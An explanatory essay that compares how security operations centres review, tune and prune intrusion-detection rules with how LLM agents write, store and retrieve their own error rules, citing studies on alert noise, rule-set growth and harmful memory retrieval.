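# Reviewing and Pruning Intrusion-Detection Rules, and Auditing the Error Rules an LLM System Writes for Itself

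## Detection rules, error rules and the cost of a false match

Intrusion detection is the practice of checking network traffic and computer logs for signs of an attack. Much of it relies on detection rules, which are written patterns that software compares with each log record or piece of traffic. When a pattern matches, the software sends an alert to an analyst. The team that investigates alerts and maintains the rules is called a security operations centre (SOC). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports that large enterprises keep hundreds to thousands of detection rules. Someone has to keep deciding which of those rules are worth analysts' attention.

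Some systems built on large language models (LLMs) now keep a collection of rules that looks similar. An LLM agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. When it makes a mistake, the model writes itself a short instruction against repeating it, and software gives the instruction back to the model when a similar task comes up. Such an instruction is an error rule, and the collection is a rule store. Humans don't write these rules and often don't read them. Whether a SOC's habits can keep a rule store in order depends on how alike the two kinds of rule are, so it helps to follow one of each from beginning to end.

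### One detection rule and its alerts

Sigma is a public format for detection rules, which each security team translates into the query language of its own log system. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, take apart a short Sigma rule about certutil, a Windows tool for handling certificates. Attackers can use its encoding option to turn a file into plain text before smuggling it out of a network. In ordinary words the rule comes to this:

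```
Read:   every record of a program starting on Windows
A:      the program's path ends in \certutil.exe
B:      the program's original file name is CertUtil.exe
C:      the command line contains -encode
Alert if (A or B) and C
```

Either A or B is enough to identify the program. B works even if an attacker renames the file, because the original name stays in the file's metadata. C matches the one option that matters. The software tests each record independently of earlier ones, so the rule's text alone determines whether a given record raises an alert. The rule includes a warning that legitimate use of the option will also trigger it. An administrator who encodes a file for a good reason produces a matching record, just as a thief does.

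Somebody therefore has to check the alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that all seven investigate alerts in much the same way. A central system collects logs, alerts and background data such as vulnerability scans, and presents the analyst with a case. The analyst then compares the case with what they know about the organisation, but this knowledge is often missing. One analyst described a flood of unfamiliar network traffic that even the networking team could not explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling anyone.

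An alert can receive one of three verdicts. A true alarm is an attack. A false alarm, as the analysts use the term, is an alert with no real security event behind it. A "benign trigger" falls between the two, because the pattern matched exactly what its author intended but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois from the centre's logs. At 03:42 one night in November 2021, an intruder connected to a database server through an account with no password, and at 03:44 downloaded three files. No rule matched either step. The first alert came in the same minute as the download, when the compromised server began scanning outside machines. By 07:11 the rules had raised 1,101 alerts, whereas an average machine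 there set off 0.14 in four hours. An analyst then recognised the incident and cut the server off, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. About an hour later, outside vendors confirmed that one of the files was malicious.

### What the owner of a noisy rule can do

If the certutil rule keeps firing on the same administrator, the rule's owner can rewrite it, add an exclusion, limit its alerts, lower its severity, switch it off or retire it. Security teams use the term "tuning" for changing a rule, or the handling of its alerts, to cut false positives.

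Rewriting a rule is often not an option, though it seems like the proper fix. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that a more precise pattern has to be validated again, and that the log record frequently contains nothing to distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one.

Adding an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from alerting in one named circumstance, takes much less work. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give the example of a Sigma rule that alerts when an account deletes or disables important scheduled tasks, such as those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Every Defender upgrade removed and re-added those tasks, which raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded account names that end in a dollar sign, which marks a machine account. The upgrades stopped raising alerts, but the rule now also misses an intruder who acts through a machine account, and the file gives no date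 or reason for reviewing the exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran consider each such choice rational, even though the exclusions pile up over the years.

Throttling limits how often a rule can raise an alert without changing the pattern it matches. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network rules in a SOC, found that rules without throttling cause significantly more work for analysts. But throttling loses detail. At the Illinois centre, the monitoring tool combines one attacker's scans into a single summary alert and drops the list of scanned machines. When Yang and colleagues looked for the targets, only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts still identified one.

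Lowering a rule's severity moves its alerts down the queue but doesn't reduce their number. Switching the rule off stops the alerts but also removes its coverage, and some bad rules provide coverage that is too important to lose. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer who sells a product called a "drop table". That is also a database command that destroys data, so every sale triggers the rule that detects database attacks. The analyst thought the rule was poor but could not turn it off.

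The last option is to retire the rule, which means the team stops using it but keeps its text and history. A later team can then see why the rule existed and bring it back.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Bad patterns are only part of the reason for all this noise. A good pattern produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough, and in logs they are very rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made the argument with Bayes' theorem. If $p$ is the share of records that belong to an attack, $d$ the share of those that the rules detect, and $f$ the share of harmless records that match by mistake, then the chance that an alert is true is

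$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

In a constructed example, a system writes 1,000,000 records, of which 10 are malicious. The rules detect 90% of the malicious records and match only 0.1% of the harmless ones. They produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990). Only about 0.9% of the alerts (9 of 1,009) are true, even though the rules correctly ignore 99.9% of harmless records.

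The formula also shows where improvement pays:

| Malicious records detected | Harmless records matched | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Perfect detection barely changes the result. Cutting the false matches by a factor of a hundred brings it close to even odds.

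Axelsson assumed slightly more favourable conditions, with 1,000,000 records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. With one false match in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of alerts are true if detection is perfect, and 58% if the detection rate is a more realistic 70%. At one false match in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. Axelsson based this partly on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because no experiments on security staff existed. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

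The calculation has a weakness for real attacks because it counts records, and one intruder can produce a thousand matching records or none. The break-in in Illinois did both at different moments of the same night.

### What the alerts turn out to be

The Illinois centre also provides the best available check on the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues obtained 115,617,526 alerts that its network monitoring raised between 2018 and 2022. The centre averaged 134,738 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020 and 24,965 a day from December 2020 to July 2022, which Yang and colleagues summarise as 24,000 to 134,000 a day. By the second period, the centre had improved its rules and installed a router that automatically blocks the most obvious attackers. Excluding the blocked alerts, about 13,764 a day remained for a team of nine.

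For the second period the researchers sorted the alerts by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| True attacks, which compromised a system or did damage | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% broadly confirms Axelsson, but a share of alerts is an unreliable measure of how well rules catch incidents. The figure amounts to 1,114 alerts from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from the database break-in. If that intruder had stayed quiet on the captured server, the share would have been more than eighty times smaller, with only one attack fewer.

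The 49% is firmer, because the researchers and two of the centre's analysts went through the alerts by category and counted only clear cases. The biggest groups were security tests by outside contractors, failures of the logging system itself, and outside web domains that the centre hosts for partners. Yang and colleagues use "false positive" only for alerts that are wrong about what happened, so they exclude benign triggers. If the term covers any alert on activity that is not an attack, benign triggers count too, and false positives made up between 49% and 73% of the centre's alerts, depending on what the unknown quarter contains.

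This is some way below the figure that practitioners like to quote. "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," a lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, adding that the team still has to look at them all. That figure is one person's rough estimate, and in the survey that preceded the interviews, one respondent put real threats at one alert in 100 and another at 50 in 200. When the interviewers asked what people meant by a false positive, most of the 99% turned out to be benign triggers. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java is correct every time, but it fires often because many companies run a lot of outdated Java.

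Rewriting the pattern can help only if the pattern is wrong. Otherwise, the missing fact is about the organisation, and changing the pattern won't supply it. This is a good reason for exclusions to be so popular.

Rules that rarely fire can matter more than any of this suggests. Four of the eleven true attacks between 2018 and 2022 produced no relevant network alert. In one of those four, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency, and the centre afterwards wrote a rule to detect mining. When an insider later tried to mine cryptocurrency too, the new rule caught the attempt with a single alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts.

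### How an LLM system writes a rule after a mistake

The mining rule is about as close as a SOC comes to an error rule, because somebody wrote it after something went wrong, to catch the same problem next time. In an LLM system, the model writes the error rules. The idea goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), whose agent described its failure in words and kept the last few descriptions for its next attempt at the same task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried the lessons over to new tasks. It kept them in a list where the model could add, edit, upvote or downvote entries, and it removed an entry once its score reached zero.

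A version of this is now in commercial use in watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, and one of its traces concerns expense claims.

1. **Mistake.** The assistant has to file a claim for a 42.75-dollar meal, with the receipt as a photo in HEIC format. It submits the claim before converting the receipt, and ends up calling the submission tool twice. In a finance system a repeated call can create a duplicate claim.
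2. **Reflection.** An LLM reads the record of the run and writes one to three short instructions about what to do differently. Here the lesson is to convert unsupported receipts before submission.
3. **Storage.** Software saves the lesson with its source task, its rationale and the situation that should trigger it. An LLM merges near-duplicates, and each merged rule carries a count of the lessons behind it, which Jayaram and colleagues call its support.
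4. **Retrieval.** When a new task arrives, the software can insert the whole store into the model's context, or only a selection. In the selective mode, rules with a support of three or more always go in. The rest compete on how similar their source task is to the new one.
5. **Decision.** A different employee files a claim with a TIFF receipt. With the lesson in its context, the assistant converts the file to PDF first and submits once.

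The second run took 10 steps, compared with 13. Jayaram and colleagues note that this is a single example with different inputs. It shows that a lesson can transfer from one task to another, but it gives little evidence of how often that helps.

Their benchmark results are better evidence. On 168 test tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% without stored rules and 89.3% with all 191 of its own. Not all of these are error rules, because 62 of the 290 raw lessons behind them came from failures and the rest came from successful runs. *RIMRULE* (2026) describes an LLM that derives rules only from failures and can compare each failed run with the correct one. IBM's system had no reference solutions when it wrote its lessons. In the benchmark study, the same model did the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them, with no human labelling.

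### Where the likeness stops

Laid side by side, the two kinds of rule match up fairly well for the first few steps:

| | Detection rule | Error rule |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | a record fits the pattern | software retrieves it for a task |
| What happens next | an analyst gets an alert | the model gets an extra instruction |
| Who judges the result | the analyst | nobody, unless someone checks the outcome |
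| Cost of a bad fit | wasted attention, missed attacks | possibly a wrong decision |
| How to narrow it | an exclusion | a condition in the rule's wording |

Retrieving an error rule roughly corresponds to matching a detection rule. The text of a Sigma rule determines whether a record matches, but whether an error rule is retrieved can also depend on what else is in the store, because retrieval returns only a limited number of rules. Jayaram and colleagues saw copies of the same lesson fill the available places and crowd out different advice.

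The bigger difference is what happens after a match. A detection rule raises an alert, whereas a retrieved error rule only adds to the text the model reads before it acts, and any effect it has is hidden inside the decision. The model may ignore the rule, or follow it and do what it would have done anyway. Every false positive that an analyst opens takes at least a little attention, but a badly chosen error rule may only add text to process, so counting retrievals is no substitute for counting false alerts.

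An audit should count harmful applications, which are cases where a retrieved error rule turns a right decision into a wrong one. Jayaram and colleagues found a clear example. Many programs return long lists in pages, and one well-supported rule was to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned." This works if the agent knows the limit, but the agent assumed 20 items when the program's default was 5. When the first page came back with 5 items, the agent concluded that it had reached the end and missed every later page. The same model had passed this task without any stored rules.

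The team rewrote the rule by hand so that the agent sets an explicit limit and continues until a page comes back empty, and the agent then completed the task again. The score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, but that is a difference of only about four tasks, and the team treats differences of fewer than about five as noise. The step-by-step account of the error is therefore far more convincing than the score.

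The high support count did not guarantee that the rule was good. Many runs had arrived at it independently, which shows that the situation is common but not that the advice is right. Retrieval scores did not help either. The average similarity between a task and its retrieved rules was 0.463 for tasks that improved and 0.468 for tasks that got worse.

Other systems fail in similar ways. In a science game described in *STRATA* (2026), an agent retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar to its own but was the opposite. It followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 on a task that an agent without memory solves. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports cases where a remembered way of checking the work gave coding agents false confidence, so they relied on a superficial check and missed part of the specification.

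Spotting a harmful application is harder than these stories suggest, because the definition requires comparing the decision made with the rule to the same decision made without it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) uses a similar definition and concludes that neither a retrieval nor a failed task is enough to establish harm. Chance also makes harm harder to spot, because results can change even when the rules don't. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from pass to fail or back.

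*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) deals with this by taking tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. This filter is sensible, but it lets through some failures that memory didn't cause. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time, whatever its memory contains, will pass three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) and then fail the fourth one time in five. The study therefore also has a judge find the first turn at which the run with memory diverges from the one without, and look for a stored item that explains the difference. The judge can also answer "no link to memory". In one failure that was traced to memory, a lesson recommended caution in reading a light bulb. The agent had already read the bulb correctly, but it spent the rest of the game looking for faults in the circuit.

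That judge does roughly the job of a SOC analyst, and ordinary deployments don't have one. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on accumulating and retrieving memories than on governing them. IBM's system has no way to mark a rule as contradicted, out of date or harmful. Jayaram and colleagues call some signal of correctness or recency the most important missing part, and say they would not run such a loop unattended without one.

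## How a managed security provider's rule sets grow and shrink

SOC analysts judge alerts, but their recorded verdicts cover only a small part of the alerts that the rules produce. The best measurements come from *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022), which analysed the rules, alerts and investigation records of a managed security service provider that monitors hundreds of networks for other organisations.

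### The provider's records

The provider bought three commercial rule sets and wrote a fourth itself. Two of the commercial sets came from Emerging Threats, one for Snort and one for Suricata, which are programs that check network traffic against detection rules. The other came from VRT, the team (now called Talos) that maintains Snort's official rules. Between 2008 and 2021 the four sets contained about 130,000 different rules.

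The provider kept all four rule sets in a version-control system, which saves every past version of a file. Vermeer and colleagues wrote a program that compares each version with the one before and counts the rules added, deleted or edited. It also separates edits that change what a rule matches from edits to its description. Each alert includes its rule's number, so the researchers could link alerts to rules. They also examined a random sample of 50 edits from each set and interviewed seven of the provider's analysts and rule writers.

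The records don't cover the same years. The history of the in-house rules starts in 2008, but the provider saved copies of the commercial sets only from 2018 or 2019. The alert logs run from mid-2009 to mid-2018, with gaps in the last year. Nearly all the edits to commercial rules in the study therefore happened after the alerts.

Analysts group suspicious alerts into incidents and investigate each incident:

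| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 62,321,663 | |
| Alerts that merited closer investigation | 735,262 | 1.2% of alerts |
| Incidents made up of those alerts | 150,437 | |
| Incidents that carried risk for the client | 13,589 | 9% of incidents |
| Successful break-ins | 106 | 0.07% of incidents |

Vermeer and colleagues call the risk in the 9% "significant", although the group includes incidents that analysts labelled low risk. Analysts also labelled 16% of incidents false positives, but that figure is less reliable. They count an incident as a true positive unless analysts marked it as a false positive or undetermined. Only 0.9% were undetermined, so true positives should make up about 83%, but the published count is 69,471, or 46%, and Vermeer and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their true positives also include incidents that analysts labelled "not interesting", some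 of which would be false positives in the broad sense.

Even if the 16% figure were reliable, it would apply only to the incidents. The other 98.8% of alerts have no such label because analysts did not consider them worth investigating.

About 0.5% of the rules, 672 in all, raised 80% of these alerts, and analysts investigated alerts from only 89 of those rules. A list of the noisiest rules needs regular updating, because the rules on it change from year to year. In any single year, some 200 to 250 rules produced 80% of the alerts, and only 18% to 50% of them were on the list again the next year. When Vermeer and colleagues looked closely at 50 of the 672, they found that 28% were normally quiet rules that a single event had set off, sometimes thousands of times in a day.

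At the other extreme, about 85% of all rules never raised an alert. The mismatch in dates inflates this figure, since a rule from 2020 can't appear in logs that end in 2018. The in-house rules give a fairer estimate because their history covers the same years as the alerts. Of 3,522 in-house rules, 2,506 (71%) never raised an alert, although some of these are also too recent to have raised one.

### Steady growth and occasional purges

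All four sets grew over the period for which the provider had records:

| Rule set | Rules at first record | Rules at last record | Rules whose matching nobody changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 20 | 2,065 | 65% |
| Emerging Threats for Snort | 46,074 | 53,000 | 84% |
| Emerging Threats for Suricata | 39,546 | 43,863 | 68% |
| VRT | 9,908 | 12,760 | 97% |

The commercial percentages cover only two or three years, which may partly explain them. The in-house figure is more informative because people had up to 13 years to change those rules.

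Deletion was rarer still. Staff deleted 12% of in-house rules without ever editing them, while the figure for the commercial sets was at most 0.6%. The Emerging Threats sets grew almost linearly until a purge removed a large batch of rules, then began growing again. Many of the purged rules matched the address of a server that criminals had used to control infected machines, or a certificate that such a server had presented. These rules become useless once the criminals abandon the server. The VRT set had almost no such rules and hardly any deletions.

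A purge works well for such rules because the vendor only has to check whether the server is still in use, not judge each rule's quality. Some error rules might be purged the same way. A rule about a bug in a particular version of a program becomes obsolete when the program is upgraded, but no similar event makes general advice such as "check the result before submitting" obsolete.

The in-house set was purged too, but not enough to stop it growing. The provider's staff gave Vermeer and colleagues a reasonable argument for keeping old rules. A new version of a malicious tool may escape the old rule, but "you cannot say for certain that an actor wouldn't use the old version." Modern sensors can also handle large rule sets, and one at this provider was running more than 65,000 rules. A rule that never fires takes up no analyst time. One interviewee admitted that nobody may notice a rule unless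 it floods the SOC or slows the system, and that there is no process for removing it.

Rules that a vendor removes may remain in the customer's copy. Security Onion, a monitoring platform that includes Suricata, keeps these rules in its database by default to protect any changes the customer has made, according to its *NIDS* manual page. An administrator can choose automatic deletion instead.

### Who learns from a false positive

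The commercial and in-house sets also received different kinds of edits. In the Emerging Threats sample, every edit that affected matching updated information about a known threat, such as an address that had changed. In the in-house sample, 36% of edits made a rule more specific and 10% made it more general. The VRT sample was more mixed, with 30% of edits making a rule more specific, 24% making it more general and 30% fixing bugs.

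In-house rules seem to benefit from having the analysts nearby. In-house rules that had contributed to at least one false-positive incident averaged 1.74 edits, against 0.88 for those that had contributed only to true positives. The gap was wider for edits to the matching pattern, at 1.38 to 0.45. The median time to an edit was 13 days after a false-positive incident, compared with more than 30 after most other kinds of incident. This is consistent with complaints leading to repairs but doesn't prove it, because a busy rule has more chances to produce a false positive and its owner also has more reasons to edit it.

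The provider never edited the commercial rules, so its analysts' verdicts had no effect on those rules' wording. Vermeer and colleagues calculated the share of each rule's incidents that were true positives. The average was 0.74 for in-house rules, 0.68 for Emerging Threats and 0.65 for VRT. In-house rules made up 3% of all rules but appeared in 27% of true-positive incidents. They also accounted for 164 of the 672 noisiest rules. In-house rules may have done better largely because the provider wrote them for serious threats to its own clients that it felt the vendors had missed.

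Practitioners elsewhere also complain about vendors. Anvilogic's *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (2026) attributes 66% of false positives to vendor rules, based on a survey of 307 practitioners conducted with the SANS Institute. Anvilogic sells tools for managing detection rules, and the percentage means little unless we know what share of the rules came from vendors. That share was about 97% at the provider in the 2022 study.

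### From a threat report to a live rule

The logs record changes to the rules but not how people decided on them. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) covers those decisions through interviews with 17 practitioners from nine organisations, held between June 2020 and March 2022. All had the authority to write or change rules. Seven worked for the same company, apparently the provider in the earlier study, so the interviews are only partly independent evidence.

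Rule writers usually create a new in-house rule after learning of a threat. They may learn of it from the organisation's own investigations, malware analysis, partner companies or public vulnerability reports. Clients also prompt new rules when they ask whether the SOC is prepared for an attack they have seen on the news. Commercial rules come ready-made, and most of the organisations use them despite complaining about the noise.

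The writer's main problem is how specific to make the rule. A rule that matches a single piece of malware will miss the next variant, but one that matches a whole family may also match ordinary traffic. A colleague often reviews the draft before it is tested on real traffic. At the company where the largest group of interviewees works, writers run a new rule on the networks of several of the company's biggest customers. If it raises no alerts there, they assume the pattern is distinctive enough and put the rule into production.

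This makes sense for rare attacks, which probably won't occur during the test. Testing does stop many rules. In the 2022 study, staff deleted 26% of the rules in the provider's test environment before they reached production. But a broken rule can also stay silent, and it would then pass a test that checks only for silence. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 participants, mostly security students, wrote Suricata rules for four scenarios. They could see the results of a few tests, while others stayed hidden. Some of their rules raised no false alerts but also missed every attack, for example because the writer had specified the wrong direction of traffic.

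Across the visible and hidden tests, the participants' rules caught 59% of the malicious samples on average. Three experienced SOC practitioners did little better, at 65%. Participants who kept working after passing the visible tests mostly failed to improve their rules because they couldn't see what they were missing. Teuwen and colleagues stress that this early stage is important because SOCs seldom rewrite a rule after a reported false positive.

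Rules can also break after they go live. *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (BetaNews, 2025) reports that the vendor CardinalOps analyzed more than 13,000 rules for central log systems and found that, on average, 13% could never fire because of problems such as a badly configured data source or a missing log field. CardinalOps has a commercial interest in finding such faults, and these are log rules rather than network rules. Still, if a rule produces no alerts, it could be because there was no attack, the rule is obsolete or the rule doesn't work.

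### Who decides to tune a rule, and on what numbers

All 17 interviewees judged live rules by the total number of alerts, and 16 also mentioned false positives. Only three treated missed attacks as a main concern. Vermeer and colleagues attribute this partly to people's jobs, since most interviewees run SOC operations and handle the alert workload directly. One of the three who worried about missed attacks works in incident response and has to deal with the consequences when attacks are missed.

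Analysts and rule writers generally decide whether to tune or disable a rule. Colleagues may check a change, but the interviewees described a lot of mutual trust and few fixed thresholds. Some would accept a rule that is wrong half the time if the threat is serious enough. Much also depends on how many alerts the analysts can handle. At one organisation, they can process about 300 a day, which is almost exactly what its commercial rules produce.

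Analysts at the 2022 provider sometimes reviewed rules on their own initiative in quiet periods. Otherwise, they usually reviewed a rule only when it raised more alerts than they would tolerate. In the worst case, a rule can raise so many alerts that it overwhelms the database as well as the staff. One vendor released a rule that raised an alert whenever a machine used SMB1, an old and insecure version of Windows file sharing that many companies still used for legitimate work. One analyst said "it broke everything" when the provider loaded the rule into its live system.

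Old rules that no longer fire get less attention. Seven organisations aim to cover the threats to a specific environment, and five of those remove a rule when the client no longer needs it, for example after replacing the vulnerable software. This is practical because their rule sets are small, with fewer than 100 rules at two of the organisations. The other organisations would have to assess thousands of rules one by one, so they tend to keep any rule for a threat that seems serious.

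### Four ways to quiet one rule

The SMB1 rule makes a good example of the controls in a network sensor. Suppose one old file server with the address 192.168.50.10 opens 100 SMB1 connections an hour for legitimate reasons. On the same day, an intruder on a laptop opens three such connections within a few minutes. The numbers and the rule's identifier are invented, but the threshold and suppress lines follow the syntax in Suricata's *Global-Thresholds* manual page:

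```
Rule 9000001: alert when a machine in $HOME_NET opens an SMB1 connection

Threshold:  threshold gen_id 1, sig_id 9000001, type limit,
            track by_src, count 1, seconds 3600
Suppress:   suppress gen_id 1, sig_id 9000001,
            track by_src, ip 192.168.50.10
Modify:     replace $HOME_NET with [$HOME_NET,!192.168.50.10]
Disable:    switch rule 9000001 off
```

The threshold limits the rule to one alert per hour from each source address. The suppress line turns off the rule's alerts for the file server only. The modification changes the rule's text so that it no longer matches the server's connections.

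| Control | Alerts from the server that day | Alerts from the laptop | What the SOC can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 3 | nothing, if analysts can keep up |
| Threshold | 24 | 1 | how many connections each machine made |
| Suppress | 0 | 3 | an intruder's SMB1 traffic from the server |
| Modify | 0 | 3 | the same, and possibly matches by other rules |
| Disable | 0 | 0 | SMB1 traffic from any machine |

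With the threshold in place, an intruder who takes over the file server can go unnoticed because the rule still produces only its usual hourly alert. Suppression removes even that alert. If another machine later receives the server's address, the suppression applies to that machine too. Leaving the address out of the suppress line is worse, because it suppresses the rule's alerts for every machine.

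The difference between suppressing and modifying a rule matters when other rules depend on it. One rule can set a mark, called a flowbit, on a connection, and another may raise an alert only if that flowbit is set. Suricata still sets the flowbit when it suppresses the first rule's alert. If someone modifies the first rule so that it doesn't match, the flowbit isn't set and the second rule doesn't raise an alert either. Disabling the first rule could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Security Onion prevents this by running a disabled rule without alerts for as long as an enabled rule needs its flowbit.

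Most interviewees' organisations could switch off a commercial rule but couldn't usefully modify it, because the vendor's next update would undo the edit. Security Onion now keeps the vendor's text and reapplies the customer's change at each update, which makes modification more practical. Exclusions written into public rules also cause problems over time, because everyone who uses the rule receives them.

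Sometimes the best repair is to the equipment that triggers the alerts. *Managing Alerts*, an older page from Security Onion's manual, advises analysts to ask first whether a change would weaken security, and to fix misconfigured equipment before they tune the rule. Here, moving the file server to a newer version of SMB would stop the alerts without reducing the SOC's coverage.

### Where the feedback breaks down

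To choose between these controls, a reviewer needs to know how often the rule fires, whether its alerts were right and why the rule exists. Most sensors count alerts automatically, but the reviewer relies on people to pass on the rest.

Analysts' verdicts on alerts tend to reach the rule writer only when there is a flood of alerts. Vermeer and colleagues found that rule writers got little regular feedback from testing or from rules that had stopped firing, and even less from missed attacks. A SOC can't count attacks it didn't detect, so its rule writers learn mainly from news of break-ins elsewhere. Teams also don't always act on the error rates they measure. In Anvilogic's survey, 59% of teams tracked their false-positive rates, but only 14% made reducing them a priority.

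Software could feed verdicts back into the rules more reliably, and some commercial products do part of this. Ndichu and colleagues warn that such a feedback loop needs a record that people can inspect. Otherwise the system may gradually suppress too many alerts, or an attacker may train it to ignore an attack by first producing many harmless-looking alerts.

Analysts often know the reason for a rule but haven't written it down. They told Vermeer and colleagues that they develop an intuition for good rules by investigating alerts on many different networks. When an analyst changes jobs, the provider loses that knowledge. Interviewees requested better documentation, including a record of past changes, more often than any other improvement, though only six of the 17 mentioned it. Vermeer and colleagues recommend that rule writers work in pairs and review each other's rules, partly so that newer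 staff can pick up this knowledge.

Newer tools at least provide a place to write down why a rule was changed. In Security Onion, an analyst can go directly from an alert to the rule's tuning page. According to Security Onion's *Detections* manual page, each rule also has a change history and a space for local notes. The software can log a change automatically, but someone still has to write the note explaining it.

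In their interviews, the researchers showed practitioners a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, asked for their opinion, and then revealed that it had produced 4,497 false positives and no true positives. This record alone doesn't justify switching the rule off, because the software may really have been outdated every time, as with the Java alerts that Alahmadi and colleagues heard about. If the client plans to update Java, the alerts are a useful list of machines that still need attention. If an old business program requires the outdated version, suppressing the alerts for the machines that run it is safer than disabling the rule everywhere. Both cases produce the same count of false positives, so the reviewer has to know something about the client to tell them apart.

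IBM's store of self-written lessons improves on some SOCs' rule sets by including a rationale with every lesson. But SOCs usually review a bad rule because it produces a flood of alerts, and a harmful error rule produces no such flood.

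## Judging a network rule by its noise and the incidents it finds

Counting alerts is enough to identify the rules that flood a SOC, but before switching one off, a reviewer also needs to know whether it has ever caught a real attack. *Ruling the Unruly*, a paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, measured both for the network rules of one commercial SOC.

### Thirty million alerts and 42 incidents

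The alerts came from two of the SOC's largest clients, an educational institution with more than 50,000 internal network addresses and an IT company with just under 5,000. Over 390 days from June 2022, Suricata sensors at the two clients raised about 30 million alerts, nearly all of them at the educational institution. The SOC reported 42 incidents, or roughly one for every 700,000 alerts. It reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack on the client succeeded, so the total leaves out most failed attacks.

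The SOC used about 290,000 rule versions. It treated about 9,000 of them as "informational" because they were noisy. Analysts used alerts from these only to hunt for threats or to support a case that began with another alert. Of the rest, 791 fired during the study, and about 80% of those averaged less than one alert a day.

To link rules with incidents, the SOC looked for alerts that matched the dates and machines in its incident reports. The researchers then calculated the "unnecessary workload" of each version of a rule as the number of alerts it had raised minus the number of incidents it had helped to detect, divided by its days in use. This measure is severe because if a rule raises 50 alerts about one successful break-in, 49 of them count as unnecessary, and so does every alert about an attack that failed. An alert that an analyst dismisses in seconds also counts as much as one that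 takes an hour.

Based on its contact with clients, the SOC believed it had reported every incident within its monitoring scope, but neither the SOC nor its clients could have counted break-ins they didn't notice. The 42 incidents therefore show which rules worked, but not what the rule set as a whole missed.

### Six principles for writing a rule

One researcher read 54 noisy rules and noted how each could have been more precise. The team condensed the notes into six principles and interviewed two experts, with 12 and 4 years of experience writing rules, until both agreed with all six. The first four principles are meant to reduce noise, and the last two are meant to keep a rule from missing variants of an attack.

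To test the principles, the researchers labelled 182 web traffic rules and sorted them into six groups of rules that detect similar threats. Within each group, they used regression to estimate how much unnecessary workload differed between rules that follow a principle and rules that don't.

| Principle | A rule that it would change | Measured relation to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Match the attack itself, not an indirect sign of it | Alerts on a default label in web requests that some malware shares with ordinary programs | 0.10 alerts a day instead of 0.51, among rules for attacks on public-facing software |
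| Alert only if the attack succeeded | Alerts on any request for the administrator page of ColdFusion, even if the server doesn't run ColdFusion | 36% less among rules for Log4j, a flaw in widely used logging software; also less in two other groups |
| Throttle repeated alerts | Alerts on every request from a vulnerability scanner | 99% less among Log4j rules; no significant effect among scanning rules |
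| Add exclusions for harmless cases | Alerts on a harmless network tool because it sends the same default label as malware | No significant effect |
| Match what stays the same between variants | Covers only one of several ColdFusion addresses that attackers use | 0.8 to 1.9 more alerts a day in three groups |
| Don't tie the pattern to one position | Misses an attack if the attacker puts another parameter first | No significant effect |

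The regression measured only noise, so the case for the last two principles rests on expert judgement that they improve coverage. The fifth clearly increases noise. The regression found no effect for exclusions, but that may not mean much, because very few of the labelled rules had any, and people tend to add them to rules that are already noisy.

Some of the larger effects are also unreliable. The Log4j group contains only nine rules, and its estimates imply that a rule that is throttled and checks for success would raise an impossible minus 2.65 alerts a day. The researchers calculate that throttling the whole group would save 67 alerts a day, but they also report that six of the nine rules were already throttled, and throttling the other three would save only about 22. In the group for infections through websites, the rules that matched a general feature were exactly those that relied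 on an indirect sign, so either could explain the extra noise.

A trial in the SOC provides better evidence. One of the two experts, a senior analyst, rewrote a set of noisy rules according to the principles, and the SOC ran both versions for 27 days. The rewritten rules raised 98% fewer alerts, a difference of 167,245. On a public dataset of recorded attacks, they detected every type of successful attack that the originals did, with 52 alerts instead of 669.

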